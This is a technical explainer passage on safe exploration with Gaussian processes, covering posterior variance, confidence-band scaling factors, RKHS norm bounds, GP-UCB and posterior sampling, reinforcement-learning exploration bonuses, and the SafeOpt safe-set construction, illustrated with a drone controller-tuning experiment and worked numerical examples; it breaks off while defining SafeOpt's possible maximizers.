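# Safe exploration guided by posterior uncertainty

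## Learning by sampling when some samples do harm

Safe exploration is the problem of finding out which actions are good by trying them, when some would do damage and nobody knows beforehand exactly which. In robotics, a bad controller setting can wreck the machine, and in medicine, a bad stimulation pattern can hurt the patient. One large family of methods fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to estimate how uncertain each untried action still is. These methods use that uncertainty to find the most informative trial and to rule out trials that might go wrong. The model is usually a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, and the uncertainty is its posterior variance, the variance that remains after the data.

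Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, tuned the controller of a small four-rotor drone, the Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, by flying it. The controller had two adjustable numbers, or gains. One set how aggressively the drone corrected errors in its position, and the other damped its speed. The manufacturer's on-board software was proprietary and no model of it was available, so they could not calculate the best gains and had to test them on the real drone. Each trial fixed a pair of gains, commanded a one-metre change of position and scored the next five seconds of flight.

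The researchers let both gains range from −0.6 to 0.1, deliberately including positive values, which certainly crash the drone. They started from (−0.4, −0.4), a poor but stable controller, and knew that lowering the gains further would lead to instability. Their safety rule was that no trial could perform significantly worse than this starting point. After 30 flights, the algorithm had found a much smoother and faster controller without breaking the rule. This result, from one vehicle doing one manoeuvre, shows that the approach can work but not how often it does. In a second experiment, with a different controller on the same drone, a search without the safety constraint did eventually test an unsafe pair of gains.

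### The problem

The general form of the problem comes from Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. An unknown function f, the field, gives a value to every point x that the agent can sample. For the drone, x is a pair of gains and f(x) is the score those gains deserve. At step t the agent picks a point x_t and receives a noisy reading

y_t = f(x_t) + noise.

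A point x is safe if f(x) ≥ h, where h is the safety threshold. The agent searches for a point where f is high, and f(x_t) ≥ h must hold at every step t, including the first.

In this version a single field measures both reward and safety, which is often too simple for a robot. A controller with high gains may follow its target closely on average and still overshoot far enough to break a limit. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore kept the same logic but used one field for reward and another for each safety function. They allowed any number of safety functions, each with its own threshold.

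Safe exploration differs from constrained optimization, which also deals with unknown limits, in requiring every sample to be safe. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) explains that constrained optimization requires only the final answer to respect the limit and explicitly allows violations during the search. (In an intermediate version, the agent is allowed a fixed number of failures.) A common constrained method multiplies the improvement it expects at a point by the probability that the point is feasible. It will test a point with a 40% chance of being feasible if the possible gain is large enough, and a failed test provides useful data about where the boundary is. A safe explorer has to infer the boundary using only samples from the safe side.

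Ordinary methods for trading off exploration against reward don't help here either. Sui and colleagues point out that these methods accept low rewards now to get better ones later, and safe exploration forbids those low rewards.

Without assumptions, the agent cannot explore safely, for two reasons. It does not know where to take its first sample, and a good reading at one point implies nothing about any other point. The first problem can be solved by giving the agent a safe seed S_0, a set of points known to be safe before learning starts. For a robot, a simulation or an engineer's experience can often provide one, though its points usually perform poorly. Solving the second problem requires an assumption about how the field's values at different points are related. This limitation applies to any algorithm. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise states that, for agents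 moving through an environment with unknown dynamics, no policy can be certified as safe without structural assumptions.

### Two kinds of not knowing

The score of an untried pair of gains is uncertain for two reasons. The first is epistemic uncertainty: nobody has measured the score, and more flights would fix that. The second is aleatoric uncertainty, or noise: two flights with identical gains give different scores, in the drone's case mostly because its starting position varies slightly. Repeated flights can determine the average score to any desired precision, but they don't reduce how much individual flights vary around it.

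The two kinds of uncertainty are separate terms in the variance of a reading. If σ_t²(x) is the posterior variance of the field at x after t samples, and σ_n² is the variance of the noise, then the next reading at x has variance σ_t²(x) + σ_n². More samples reduce only the first term.

A safety guarantee can cover either the underlying value or the noisy measurement of it. The condition f(x_t) ≥ h applies to the underlying value, so a sample can count as safe even when its reading falls below h. Stenger and colleagues instead apply the requirement to the noisy outcome of each trial. An engineer would want their version if a single bad outcome could do the damage, such as a reactor overheating once.

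### What a Gaussian process infers from a reading

The standard textbook account is by Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in the chapter *Regression*. A Gaussian process (GP) is a collection of random variables, here the values of the field at all its points, of which any finite number have a joint normal distribution. A mean function and a kernel specify it completely. Most users set the mean function to zero before there are data. The kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the values at x and x′. Most kernels fall off with distance, which expresses the assumption that similar actions have similar results.

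The squared exponential kernel is the usual example:

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²).

Here s² is the prior variance, which sets how large the field's values are likely to be, and ℓ is the length scale, roughly the distance one has to move before the field can change significantly. For the drone, Berkenkamp and colleagues instead chose a Matérn kernel, which allows rougher functions, with a length scale of 0.05 for each gain. This is cautious for a range 0.7 wide. The scores of two controllers that differ by 0.1 in one gain then have a correlation of only about 0.14, so a good flight gives little evidence about controllers outside its immediate neighbourhood.

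Now suppose that the agent has sampled t points. Collect the readings in a vector y_t, the kernel values between x and the sampled points in a vector k_t(x), and the kernel values among the sampled points in a matrix K_t. With a prior mean of zero and normal noise, the posterior is again a GP, with mean and variance

μ_t(x) = k_t(x)ᵀ (K_t + σ_n² I)⁻¹ y_t

σ_t²(x) = k(x, x) − k_t(x)ᵀ (K_t + σ_n² I)⁻¹ k_t(x),

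where I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the readings. The variance is the prior variance minus a term for whatever the samples have revealed about x.

One reading is enough to see how this works. Take a squared exponential kernel with length scale 1 and prior variance 1, noise variance 0.01, and a single reading y = 1 at x = 0. The matrix K_t + σ_n² I is then just the number 1.01. At x = 1 the kernel value is e^(−1/2) ≈ 0.607, which gives a mean of 0.607/1.01 ≈ 0.60 and a variance of 1 − 0.607²/1.01 ≈ 0.64, or a standard deviation of 0.80. The same sum at other points gives this:

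| Point x | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation |
|--|--|--|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

One length scale away from the sampled point, the reading raises the estimate well above zero but reduces the standard deviation by only a fifth. Three length scales away, the prediction is almost the same as the prior.

Taking more readings at x = 0 barely reduces the uncertainty at x = 1. After a hundred readings at x = 0, the standard deviation there drops from 0.10 to 0.01, but at x = 1 it only drops from 0.797 to 0.795. The next reading at x = 0 will still scatter by about 0.10 because of the noise. To learn about x = 1, the agent has to sample closer to it, which is a problem if x = 1 might be unsafe.

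All of this depends on the chosen length scale. With ℓ = 0.3 and the same reading, the mean at x = 1 is 0.00 and the standard deviation is 1.00. With ℓ = 3, they are 0.94 and 0.34. The same reading can therefore leave x = 1 wholly unknown or make it look fairly safe.

The length scale also affects how much variation is counted as noise. Rasmussen and Williams generated data from a GP with a length scale of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, then fixed the length scale at wrong values and fitted the other settings to the data. With a length scale of 3, the fitted noise standard deviation rose to 0.89 because the model attributed real variation in the function to noise. With a length scale of 0.3, it fell to 0.00005, and the model fitted sharp swings in the function to nearby readings that differed only because of noise. The division between uncertainty that more data can remove and uncertainty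 that it can't therefore depends partly on the model.

### Variance ignores the values observed

With fixed kernel settings, the posterior variance depends on where the agent sampled but not on the readings y_t, which affect only the posterior mean.

If the single reading at x = 0 had been −5 instead of 1, it would be about five standard deviations from the mean under the prior, which should make anyone suspect that something is wrong with the model. The posterior mean at x = 1 would be −3.00 instead of 0.60, but the standard deviation there would still be 0.80.

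Rasmussen and Williams mention in passing that the posterior variance of a Gaussian process depends on where the samples are taken and not on the values observed, which is a property of the normal distribution. This is very convenient for planning, because an agent can work out how uncertain it will be after any given list of samples before taking a single one, and choose the list accordingly. It is also a serious limitation for safety. Posterior variance measures how well the samples cover the neighbourhood of a point, assuming the kernel and noise level are right, but not how well the model has been predicting. If the kernel is wrong, or someone has tampered with the readings, or the field has changed since the agent took them, the variance still shrinks by the calculated amount as samples are added.

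The obvious remedy is to re-estimate the kernel settings as readings arrive, so that surprising values can change the length scale and, through it, the variance. This is common in ordinary Bayesian optimization (the search for a function's maximum with few evaluations, using a model of this kind), although Stenger and colleagues warn that estimates from a handful of readings can be poor. It is riskier in safe exploration, where the algorithm uses the model to choose data and then re-estimates the model from those data. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that the resulting intervals need not contain the true function. Their safety argument relied on those intervals, so they fixed all kernel settings before the first flight. Many later applications did the same. This is reasonable, but it leaves whoever picks the settings responsible for getting them right, and a bad choice will not show up in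 the variance.

### How rough may the field be?

A GP describes a random function, but the drone's true score function is fixed but unknown. Proving any guarantee about it requires a limit on how wildly it can vary, and two such limits recur throughout the literature.

The Lipschitz constant L, the simpler of the two, is an upper limit on how much the field changes per unit of distance, so |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′), where d is the distance between the two points. On a hillside, it would be the steepest gradient anywhere. If f(x) is 1 above the safety threshold and L = 2, every point within a distance of 0.5 from x is also safe.

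The RKHS norm takes longer to explain. Every kernel has a family of functions that belongs to it, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). The basic members are sums of kernel-shaped bumps, α_1 k(x, x_1) + α_2 k(x, x_2) + …, with a weight α_i on the bump centred at x_i, and the rest of the family consists of limits of such sums. The norm measures how much weight it takes to build the function. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give the formula from which one can compute it for any such sum:

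‖f‖_k² = Σ_i Σ_j α_i α_j k(x_i, x_j).

With the squared exponential kernel of length scale 1 and prior variance 1 again, consider a smooth function that equals 1 at the points 0, 0.5 and 1, and a jagged one that takes the values 1, −1 and 1 there. Kernel bumps centred at those points reproduce the smooth values with weights of about 2.4, −3.2 and 2.4, which gives a norm of 1.25. The jagged values need weights of about 38, −69 and 38, which gives a norm of 12.1. In each case, no function in the family can pass through the same values with a smaller norm. The jagged function needs such large weights because the bumps are wide compared with its swings, so large positive and negative contributions must almost cancel to produce them.

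Roughness in this sense depends on the kernel. Shortening the length scale to 0.25 reduces the norm needed to produce the same jagged values to only 1.9, because narrow bumps produce them easily. A norm bound B, the upper limit on ‖f‖_k that an algorithm assumes, is therefore meaningful only for a specified kernel.

A limit on the norm also limits how fast the field can change. For kernels with the same prior variance everywhere,

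|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖_k · √(2(k(x, x) − k(x, x′))),

and *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) builds its safety test on this kind of continuity. In the example with length scale 1, a field with norm at most 2 can change by no more than 0.97 over a distance of 0.5. More generally, a squared exponential kernel with prior variance 1 turns a norm bound B into a Lipschitz constant of at most B/ℓ. The reverse does not hold. The function |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but because of its kink at zero it has no finite norm at all under a squared exponential kernel on an interval around zero.

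On a finite set of points the kink is not an obstacle, because with many common kernels every function on a finite set has a finite norm, as Sui and colleagues observe. But the agent needs a numerical upper bound on that norm before it starts sampling. The same goes for the Lipschitz constant L. Researchers disagree about what an engineer can reasonably be expected to supply. Berkenkamp and colleagues found a kernel more intuitive to specify than a Lipschitz constant and dropped L from their practical algorithm. Fiedler and colleagues consider a norm bound very hard to derive from realistic prior knowledge and prefer to rely on L. Neither number can be looked up, and for L Stenger and colleagues suggest only a sensitivity analysis or an estimate from a simulator.

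## From posterior variance to error bounds and the choice of the next sample

To avoid crashing the drone, the algorithm had to judge untried gains by an interval around the posterior mean. Fiedler and colleagues set out what such an interval must achieve. With probability at least 1 − δ, where the user chooses a small δ, the field has to lie within

μ_t(x) ± β_t σ_t(x)

at every point x and after every number of samples t. An interval with this property is a confidence band. The common bounds all have this form and differ only in the scaling factor β_t. A popular shortcut is to set β_t = 2, because a normal variable lies within two standard deviations of its mean about 95% of the time.

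### Why two standard deviations are not enough

The 95% applies to one point at one moment. If the errors at 100 points were independent, the chance that all of them stayed within two standard deviations would be less than 1%. Errors at neighbouring points are correlated, so the real chance is higher. But an algorithm that searches for high values tends to pick points whose values the model overestimates, and it does this after every sample.

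Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, widened the band to cover all points and times. Suppose that the agent can choose among |D| points. A normal variable lies more than c standard deviations from its mean with probability at most e^(−c²/2), so the chance of this happening at any of the points is at most |D| e^(−c²/2). To cover all steps as well, they gave step t a share of 6/(π²t²) of the total failure probability δ, because these shares add up to 1. Solving for c gives

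β_t = √(2 ln(|D| π² t² / 6δ)).

β_t is the square of this number. With 1,000 points and δ = 0.01, the number itself is 4.9 at the first step and 6.5 at the hundredth. It grows fairly slowly with the number of points and steps because both enter only through a logarithm.

### A random function and a fixed one

This calculation treats the field as a random draw from the Gaussian process, so the failure probability δ covers both the draw and the noise. If a manufacturer had a large fleet of drones whose score functions really did vary like such draws, it could expect at most one drone in a hundred to have a score function that ever leaves its band. But the owner of a single drone has one fixed function, and the band may fail nearly every time for that function. Fiedler and colleagues point out that safe optimization is normally like the single owner's case, in which the function is fixed and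 only the data are random.

A guarantee for a fixed function requires a norm bound B and holds for every function with norm at most B. Neither this guarantee nor the one for random draws implies the other. With the usual kernels, a function drawn from the Gaussian process has an infinite RKHS norm, as Srinivas and colleagues note, because draws are rougher than the functions in the kernel's RKHS. The function of smallest norm through a draw's values at n points has an expected squared norm of exactly n, which grows without limit as points are added. So a user who believes that the field is a draw from the process can't also assume a finite B.

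For a fixed function f, the error of the posterior mean has two parts. The first would remain even with noiseless readings, because the agent has sampled only some points and the model smooths between them. It is at most ‖f‖_k σ_t(x), and so at most B σ_t(x), where B is the assumed upper bound on ‖f‖_k. The second part comes from the noise, and its size depends on how much the model can learn from the sampled points, since a model that responds strongly to readings also responds strongly to their errors.

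### Information gain

The standard measure of how much a set of samples can reveal is the information gain. It is the mutual information between the readings and the field, which is the amount by which the readings reduce the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of the model's beliefs about the field. For a set A of sampled points with kernel matrix K_A, it equals

½ ln det(I + K_A/λ),

where λ is the noise variance that the model assumes, written σ_n² in the posterior formulas earlier. The maximum information gain γ_t is the largest value that any choice of t points can give.

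With a prior variance of 1 and λ = 0.01, a single reading has an information gain of ½ ln 101 ≈ 2.3. A hundred readings at the same point have a total gain of only 4.6, while a hundred at points too far apart to be correlated would have a gain of 231. In a bounded region with a smooth kernel, the agent soon runs out of uncorrelated points, so γ_t grows slowly.

Srinivas and colleagues also showed that the gain is a sum over the samples,

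½ Σ_s ln(1 + σ²_{s−1}(x_s)/λ),

in which each sample contributes according to how uncertain its point was just before the agent took it. If γ_t grows more slowly than t, the agent cannot go on finding very uncertain points for ever. Almost every guarantee about learning speed in this field comes down to this fact.

How fast γ_t grows depends on the kernel. For the squared exponential kernel in d dimensions, it grows at most as fast as (ln t)^(d+1). For a Matérn kernel, whose parameter ν sets how smooth its functions are, Srinivas and colleagues proved a limit of roughly t^(d(d+1)/(2ν+d(d+1))). *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* (Vakili, Khezeli and Picheny, 2020) lowered this to t^(d/(2ν+d)), up to logarithmic factors, and only those factors could still be improved. For ν = 5/2 and two parameters to tune (d = 2), as with the drone, the exponent fell from 0.55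 to 0.29.

The proof splits the kernel into a series of independent patterns with decreasing weights. Samples can reveal only the patterns large enough to stand out from the noise. There are few of these for the squared exponential kernel, because its weights fall exponentially, and many more for Matérn kernels, whose weights fall as a power of the pattern's position in the series.

### Three bounds for a fixed function

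Srinivas and colleagues gave the first band for a fixed function in 2009. Written in terms of B, it uses

β_t = √(2B² + 300 γ_t ln³(t/δ)),

and requires noise that never exceeds a known limit. The constant 300 and the cubed logarithm make the band extremely wide.

Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, removed both. Their band after t samples has

β_t = B + R √(2(γ_t + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

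Here R is the noise scale. The noise must be R-sub-Gaussian, which roughly means that large errors are no more likely than under a normal distribution with standard deviation R. Chowdhury and Gopalan's analysis uses the Gaussian process only to calculate the estimate and its width, and neither the field nor the noise has to follow it. The theorem sets the model's noise variance λ slightly above 1, whatever the real noise is. Their simulations used λ = R², which the theorem does not cover.

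A better bound was already available in Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis of 2012, but few researchers in machine learning had noticed it. Fiedler and colleagues derive from it a band that works for any positive λ:

β_t = B + (R/√λ) · √(ln det(I + K_t/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

An agent can compute this directly from the points it has sampled. It no longer has to find γ_t, which is a maximum over all the points it might have sampled and is often hard to calculate.

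Whitehouse, Wu and Ramdas (2023), in *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB*, give a short proof of the underlying inequality. They use the noise in the readings to construct a quantity that starts at 1, never becomes negative and does not increase on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that such a quantity ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The resulting bound holds for all steps at once, without dividing δ among them, even though the agent uses earlier readings to choose each new point. It also holds for all points, because the proof bounds the effect of the noise once for the whole function, and x enters only through σ_t(x).

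The earlier example, a single reading of 1 at x = 0 with a prior variance of 1, shows how much the bounds differ. Let R = 0.1, B = 2 and δ = 0.01. With λ = 0.01, the ratio R/√λ is 1, and the formula from the thesis gives

β = 2 + √(ln 101 + 2 ln 100) = 2 + √(4.6 + 9.2) ≈ 5.7.

The posterior standard deviation at x = 0 is 0.0995, so the band's half-width there is 0.57. The common choice β = 2 would give 0.20.

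| Source of β | Model's λ | β | Band at x = 0 |
|--|--|--|--|
| Common choice | 0.01 | 2 | 0.79 to 1.19 |
| Abbasi-Yadkori | 0.01 | 5.7 | 0.42 to 1.56 |
| Chowdhury and Gopalan | about 1 | 2.3 | −1.16 to 2.16 |
| Srinivas and colleagues | 0.01 | over 300 | wider than −30 to 30 |

With a prior variance of 1 and a norm of at most 2, the field lies between −2 and 2 everywhere, so the oldest bound adds nothing to what the agent knew before sampling. Chowdhury and Gopalan's bound adds a little. Its β is small, but a λ near 1 in the model corresponds to a very noisy reading, which leaves a standard deviation of 0.71 even at the sampled point.

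After one reading, even the best of the three is loose at other points. At x = 1, one length scale away, it gives 0.60 ± 4.56, again wider than the range from −2 to 2. Suppose that values below 0 are harmful. The lower edge of the band stays above 0 only within a distance of 0.14 from the sampled point. With β = 2, it stays above 0 up to a distance of 0.46, but without a guarantee. This shortcut is tempting because it lets the agent move more than three times as far, but whether the extra distance is safe depends on luck and on how conservative the rest of the model is. Fiedler and colleagues found that, to their knowledge, every implementation of the best-known safe algorithm had used some heuristic of this kind, which voids the algorithm's theoretical guarantee.

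More data narrow the error bound because σ_t usually falls much faster than β_t rises. After a hundred readings at x = 0, β_t is 6.3, but the standard deviation is 0.01 and the half-width is 0.06.

Like the posterior variance, β_t does not depend on the values of the readings, so surprising values never widen the band. With a reading of −5 instead of 1, the band at x = 0 would run from −5.52 to −4.38. A field with norm at most 2 must stay between −2 and 2, so at least one assumption must be false. A user who compares the band with this range will notice the contradiction, but an algorithm that only applies the formula will continue as usual.

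### Choosing the next sample

The agent can use a band to choose its samples deliberately. Most of the literature uses one of four rules for this, and the same example can illustrate them. The agent may now sample anywhere from x = 0 to x = 3, and it still has only the reading of 1 at x = 0.

The simplest rule is maximum-variance sampling. Given the kernel, the assumed noise variance and the points sampled so far, it computes σ_t(x) for every candidate and returns the point where σ_t(x) is largest, which is x = 3 in the example. The rule suits an agent whose goal is an accurate map of the whole field. Finding the most informative set of samples exactly is computationally infeasible in general, but Srinivas and colleagues show that this rule always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest information gain possible with the same number of samples. This guarantee follows from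 diminishing returns, since taking other samples first never increases the information a sample adds.

The sum formula also shows how quickly the map improves. Because each sample is taken at the most uncertain point and the largest remaining variance never increases, the largest standard deviation after T samples is at most roughly √(2λγ_T/T), once γ_T/T is small. But the rule doesn't use the readings, so it will keep returning to a region where they have shown low reward. It therefore has no guarantee of low regret, which is the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best point.

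GP-UCB (Gaussian process upper confidence bound) does use the readings. It computes the upper edge of the band at every candidate from the posterior mean, the posterior standard deviation and β_t, and returns the point where that edge is highest. A point can be chosen because its estimate is high or because it is very uncertain. In the example, the next sample is at x = 1.9 with β = 5.7 and at x = 1.3 with β = 2.

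The regret guarantee takes three steps to derive:

1. The upper edge at the chosen point is at least as high as the upper edge at the best point, which is at least as high as the best value itself.
2. The true value at the chosen point is no lower than the lower edge there. The loss from this sample is therefore at most the width of the band, 2β_t σ_t(x).
3. The sum formula for information gain limits how many wide bands the agent can encounter. Adding up the losses gives a total regret of at most β_T √(C γ_T T), where C = 8/ln(1 + 1/λ).

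If the regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per sample goes to zero. For a field drawn from the Gaussian process, β_T grows very slowly and the regret is roughly √(γ_T T). For a fixed function, β_T grows with √γ_T, which raises the regret to roughly γ_T √T. The two rates differ only by logarithmic factors with a squared exponential kernel, but the difference matters a great deal with Matérn kernels. For ν = 5/2 and six parameters to tune, γ_T √T grows as T^1.05, which guarantees nothing because regret can never grow faster than T.

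For more than a decade, nobody knew whether this was a failure of the algorithm or only of the proof. Whitehouse and colleagues showed that it was largely a failure of the proof. They let the model's noise variance λ increase with the planned number of samples, at a rate that depends on the kernel's smoothness. In the same example, the regret bound then grows as T^0.85. With two numbers to tune, it grows as T^0.72, compared with T^0.79 from the older argument and T^0.64 for the best possible algorithm. They suspect that GP-UCB cannot close the remaining gap, because its band must estimate the entire function even though the algorithm only needs to locate the maximum.

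Researchers often get better results with a narrower confidence band than the theory prescribes. Srinivas and colleagues divided their theoretical β_t by about 2.2 after testing different values on simulated fields. In ordinary optimization, the worst outcome of narrowing the band is that the search settles on a mediocre point. A safe explorer also uses the band's lower edge to decide which points it may sample, so dividing β_t by 2.2 weakens its protection against unsafe samples.

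Elimination uses both edges, and *Adversarial Attacks on Gaussian Process Bandits* (Han and Scarlett, 2022) describes a standard version. The algorithm takes the same inputs as GP-UCB and finds the highest lower edge anywhere. It discards any point whose upper edge is below that value, because such a point cannot be the best. It then samples the most uncertain remaining point. In the example, all upper edges are still above the highest lower edge, so the algorithm discards nothing and samples next at x = 3.

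Its guarantee bounds the number of bad samples, meaning those whose value is more than Δ below the maximum. For elimination with a smooth enough kernel, the bound doesn't depend on how long the agent runs. For GP-UCB, the bound grows slowly with the number of samples. Both bounds grow at least as fast as 1/Δ² as Δ shrinks.

Posterior sampling, also known as Thompson sampling, uses a random draw instead of the band. The agent draws one complete function from the posterior and samples where that function is highest. It therefore chooses each point with the probability that the point is the best according to the model. For fixed functions, Chowdhury and Gopalan had to widen the posterior before drawing, by a factor almost equal to their β_t. They proved a regret bound of roughly γ_T √(dT), which is worse than their bound for GP-UCB by a factor of √d. They attribute the difference to a step in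 the proof that replaces the continuous region with a grid.

Experiments do not consistently favour GP-UCB or posterior sampling. Chowdhury and Gopalan's version of GP-UCB had the lowest regret on simulated fields with a known kernel, in runs of 30,000 samples. Posterior sampling had the lowest regret on readings from temperature and light sensors in two office buildings. Older heuristics without regret guarantees beat both methods on two standard test functions, for which no algorithm had the right kernel. Chowdhury and Gopalan suspect that GP-UCB and posterior sampling are more sensitive to a wrong kernel than the heuristics are.

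### Low regret does not prevent harm

Suppose again that values below 0 are harmful. The posterior gives the probability of harm at the point that each rule would sample next:

| Rule | Next sample | Probability of a value below 0 |
|--|--|--|
| Maximum variance | x = 3 | 50% |
| Elimination | x = 3 | 50% |
| GP-UCB, β = 5.7 | x = 1.9 | 43% |
| GP-UCB, β = 2 | x = 1.3 | 31% |

Posterior sampling would pick a random point anywhere in the range. A second sample at x = 0 would almost certainly be harmless, but the agent would learn very little from it. In this example, the next sample is dangerous according to the model, but none of the rules takes that into account. GP-UCB ranks points only by how good they might be. Elimination uses lower edges, but only to discard points that cannot be the best, so a point with a very low lower edge remains a candidate as long as its upper edge is high.

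The regret guarantees permit crashes because they limit only the total loss. A regret of √T over 10,000 samples allows a total loss of 100, which could be a loss of 0.01 on every sample or a loss of 1 in each of a hundred crashes. Elimination limits the number of bad samples, but the first one may destroy the drone. Assigning a very large negative reward to a crash doesn't solve the problem either, because it creates a steep drop in the field. Modeling that drop requires a larger B or a shorter length scale, which widens the band and gives the agent more uncertain points to investigate.

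### Uncertainty in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an action brings a reward and moves the agent to a new state, which determines what it can do next. The agent learns a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state. It may have to pass through many unrewarding states to reach an informative one, so it needs to plan its exploration several steps ahead.

Posterior sampling carries over almost unchanged. The agent starts with a prior over environments, which covers the rewards and the probabilities of moving between states. It draws one environment from the posterior, computes the best policy for it, follows that policy for a while, and then updates the posterior with what it observed. Strens proposed this in 2000, and Osband and colleagues analysed it in 2013. If the drawn environment lacks a cliff that exists in the real one, the policy may lead the agent over it.

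Most other methods add a bonus for uncertainty to the reward. A popular bonus is the error in predicting the next state, but this doesn't separate noise from what the agent could still learn. An agent with this bonus can get stuck in front of a source of pure noise, where its predictions are always wrong and it never learns anything. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) instead analyses a bonus based on information gain, which is the reduction in entropy of the agent's beliefs about the environment after one more transition. The paper proves that this bonus falls to zero as the agent becomes certain about the environment, however noisy it is, so the bonus eventually stops distorting the original task. Computing it exactly is rarely feasible, so the paper approximates the posterior with simplified Gaussian processes, Gaussian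 processes on top of neural networks, or ensembles of neural networks. A planner that looked several steps ahead with these bonuses clearly outperformed the baselines, particularly where rewards were rare.

Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, object to adding a bonus to an estimated reward at all, because where the bonus is large the estimate is unreliable. Their agent plans with a weighted average:

(1 − P) · estimated reward + P · uncertainty,

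where P is the current uncertainty about an action in a given state, divided by its maximum. In the simplest version, the uncertainty after N visits is 1/√N. With a maximum of 1, P is 1 after one visit, 0.5 after four and 0.1 after a hundred. The agent explores at first and gradually starts to rely on its reward estimates.

For environments with a finite number S of states and A of actions, Ma and Lee prove that the regret after T steps grows roughly as H^1.5 √(SAT), where H is approximately the number of future steps that matter to the agent. For large T, no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. They also prove an upper bound on the number of steps at which the agent's policy is clearly worse than the best one, and they believe their algorithm is the first with a nearly optimal bound of this kind in this setting without a simulator. The weighted average is a problem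 for safety because, when P is 1, the estimated reward has a weight of zero, so even a strong indication that an action is harmful has no effect on the plan.

### Neural approximations and their calibration

Exact Gaussian processes become slow with many samples, and a fixed kernel on raw inputs such as camera images rarely measures similarity well. Large reinforcement learning systems therefore use neural networks, whose posterior variance is not easy to calculate. Researchers usually train an ensemble of networks from different random starting points instead, and use the differences between their predictions as a measure of uncertainty. However, the predictions are not guaranteed to differ where data are missing.

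*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a simulated regression problem with clusters of data separated by gaps. With an ensemble of ten networks, the uncertainty almost vanished in the gaps. The paper then tried a method that adds a fixed random function to each trainable network. The trainable part learns to cancel the random part wherever there are data, and elsewhere the random parts should keep the networks' predictions different. When the fixed functions were ordinary random networks, the uncertainty in the gaps collapsed again, because those functions were almost straight lines. A network that cancels a straight line on both sides of a gap usually cancels it in between as well.

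Replacing the random networks with sums of random cosine waves worked. The sums were chosen to imitate draws from a Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel, and the uncertainty then grew with distance from the data, as it does in an exact Gaussian process. However, the user must again choose or tune a length scale, and the method again assumes that distance between inputs is a meaningful measure of similarity.

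A second difficulty arises when the network estimates long-term value, the total reward an agent can expect from a state onwards. The standard training method uses the network's own estimate for the next state as part of the target. The fixed random functions then enter the targets as if they were noisy rewards, and the errors spread from state to state. Diaz-Bone and colleagues solved this by training separate networks for the rewards and for the uncertainty. In a simulated task of swinging up a pole on a cart, the uncertainty then distinguished unfamiliar states from familiar ones better and correlated more strongly with the actual error.

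Both measures suit exploration, where the agent mainly needs to know which states it understands least. A safety guarantee also depends on the absolute size of the uncertainty. Halving every uncertainty estimate would change neither measure, but it would halve the width of a band built from those estimates, and the band might then no longer contain the true value.

DEVOTE, the final algorithm from Diaz-Bone and colleagues, moves further away from a posterior. Passing on positive and negative deviations from state to state would preserve the whole distribution of possible values, but they found that passing on only the absolute size of the deviations made exploration more stable and more effective. This produces a bonus for reachable unfamiliar states, and the agent follows an optimistic policy based on that bonus whenever it acts in the environment. Across their tests, DEVOTE reached more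 new states and earned higher rewards than strong competing methods. But the bonus can only raise a state's estimated value, so it doesn't provide the lower bound that a safe explorer needs.

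## Growing a set of points known to be safe

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, uses the lower edge of the confidence band to certify points as safe. It samples only from the set of certified points, which starts as the safe seed S_0 and grows as readings narrow the band. The agent has to divide its samples between enlarging the set and finding the best point in it. Most later algorithms keep this design and change one part of it.

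### How a point gets its certificate

SafeOpt works on a finite set of candidate points, such as a grid. At step t it computes the band from the posterior,

Q_t(x) = [μ_{t−1}(x) − β_t σ_{t−1}(x), μ_{t−1}(x) + β_t σ_{t−1}(x)],

and intersects it with all earlier bands at the same point:

C_t(x) = C_{t−1}(x) ∩ Q_t(x).

Before the first sample, C_0(x) is [h, ∞) for seed points, which are assumed safe, and the whole real line for all other points. C_t(x) has lower end l_t(x), upper end u_t(x), and width w_t(x) = u_t(x) − l_t(x).

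The lower edge of a single band Q_t can drop from one step to the next, because a low reading pulls the posterior mean down and β_t rises over time. The algorithm therefore intersects the bands, so that the lower end l_t never drops and a point that has a certificate keeps it. Intersecting the bands doesn't make them any less reliable, because a field that lies inside every band also lies inside their intersection. An empty intersection would be a useful warning that the field had left at least one band, but the published algorithm doesn't check for it.

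The safe set is

S_t = {x′ : l_t(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h for some x in S_{t−1}}.

The agent takes the lower end of the band at a certified point x and subtracts the largest drop that the Lipschitz constant allows between x and x′. If the result is at or above the threshold, the agent certifies x′ as safe.

Suppose the candidate points lie on a line starting at x = 0, with L = 1 and h = 0, and x = 0 is the only seed. After some samples there, the lower end of the band is 0.4, which certifies all points out to x = 0.4. The agent then samples at x = 0.4 and finds a lower end of 0.3, which certifies points out to 0.7. At x = 0.7 the lower end is 0.05, so the safe set grows only to 0.75. The length of each step depends on how far the lower end is above the threshold, so the steps get shorter as the agent approaches a dangerous region.

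### Which certified point to sample

Two groups of certified points are worth sampling. The possible maximizers are those that could still be the best point in the safe set:

M_t = {x in S_t : u_t(x) ≥ the highest l_t(x′) of any x′ in S_t}.

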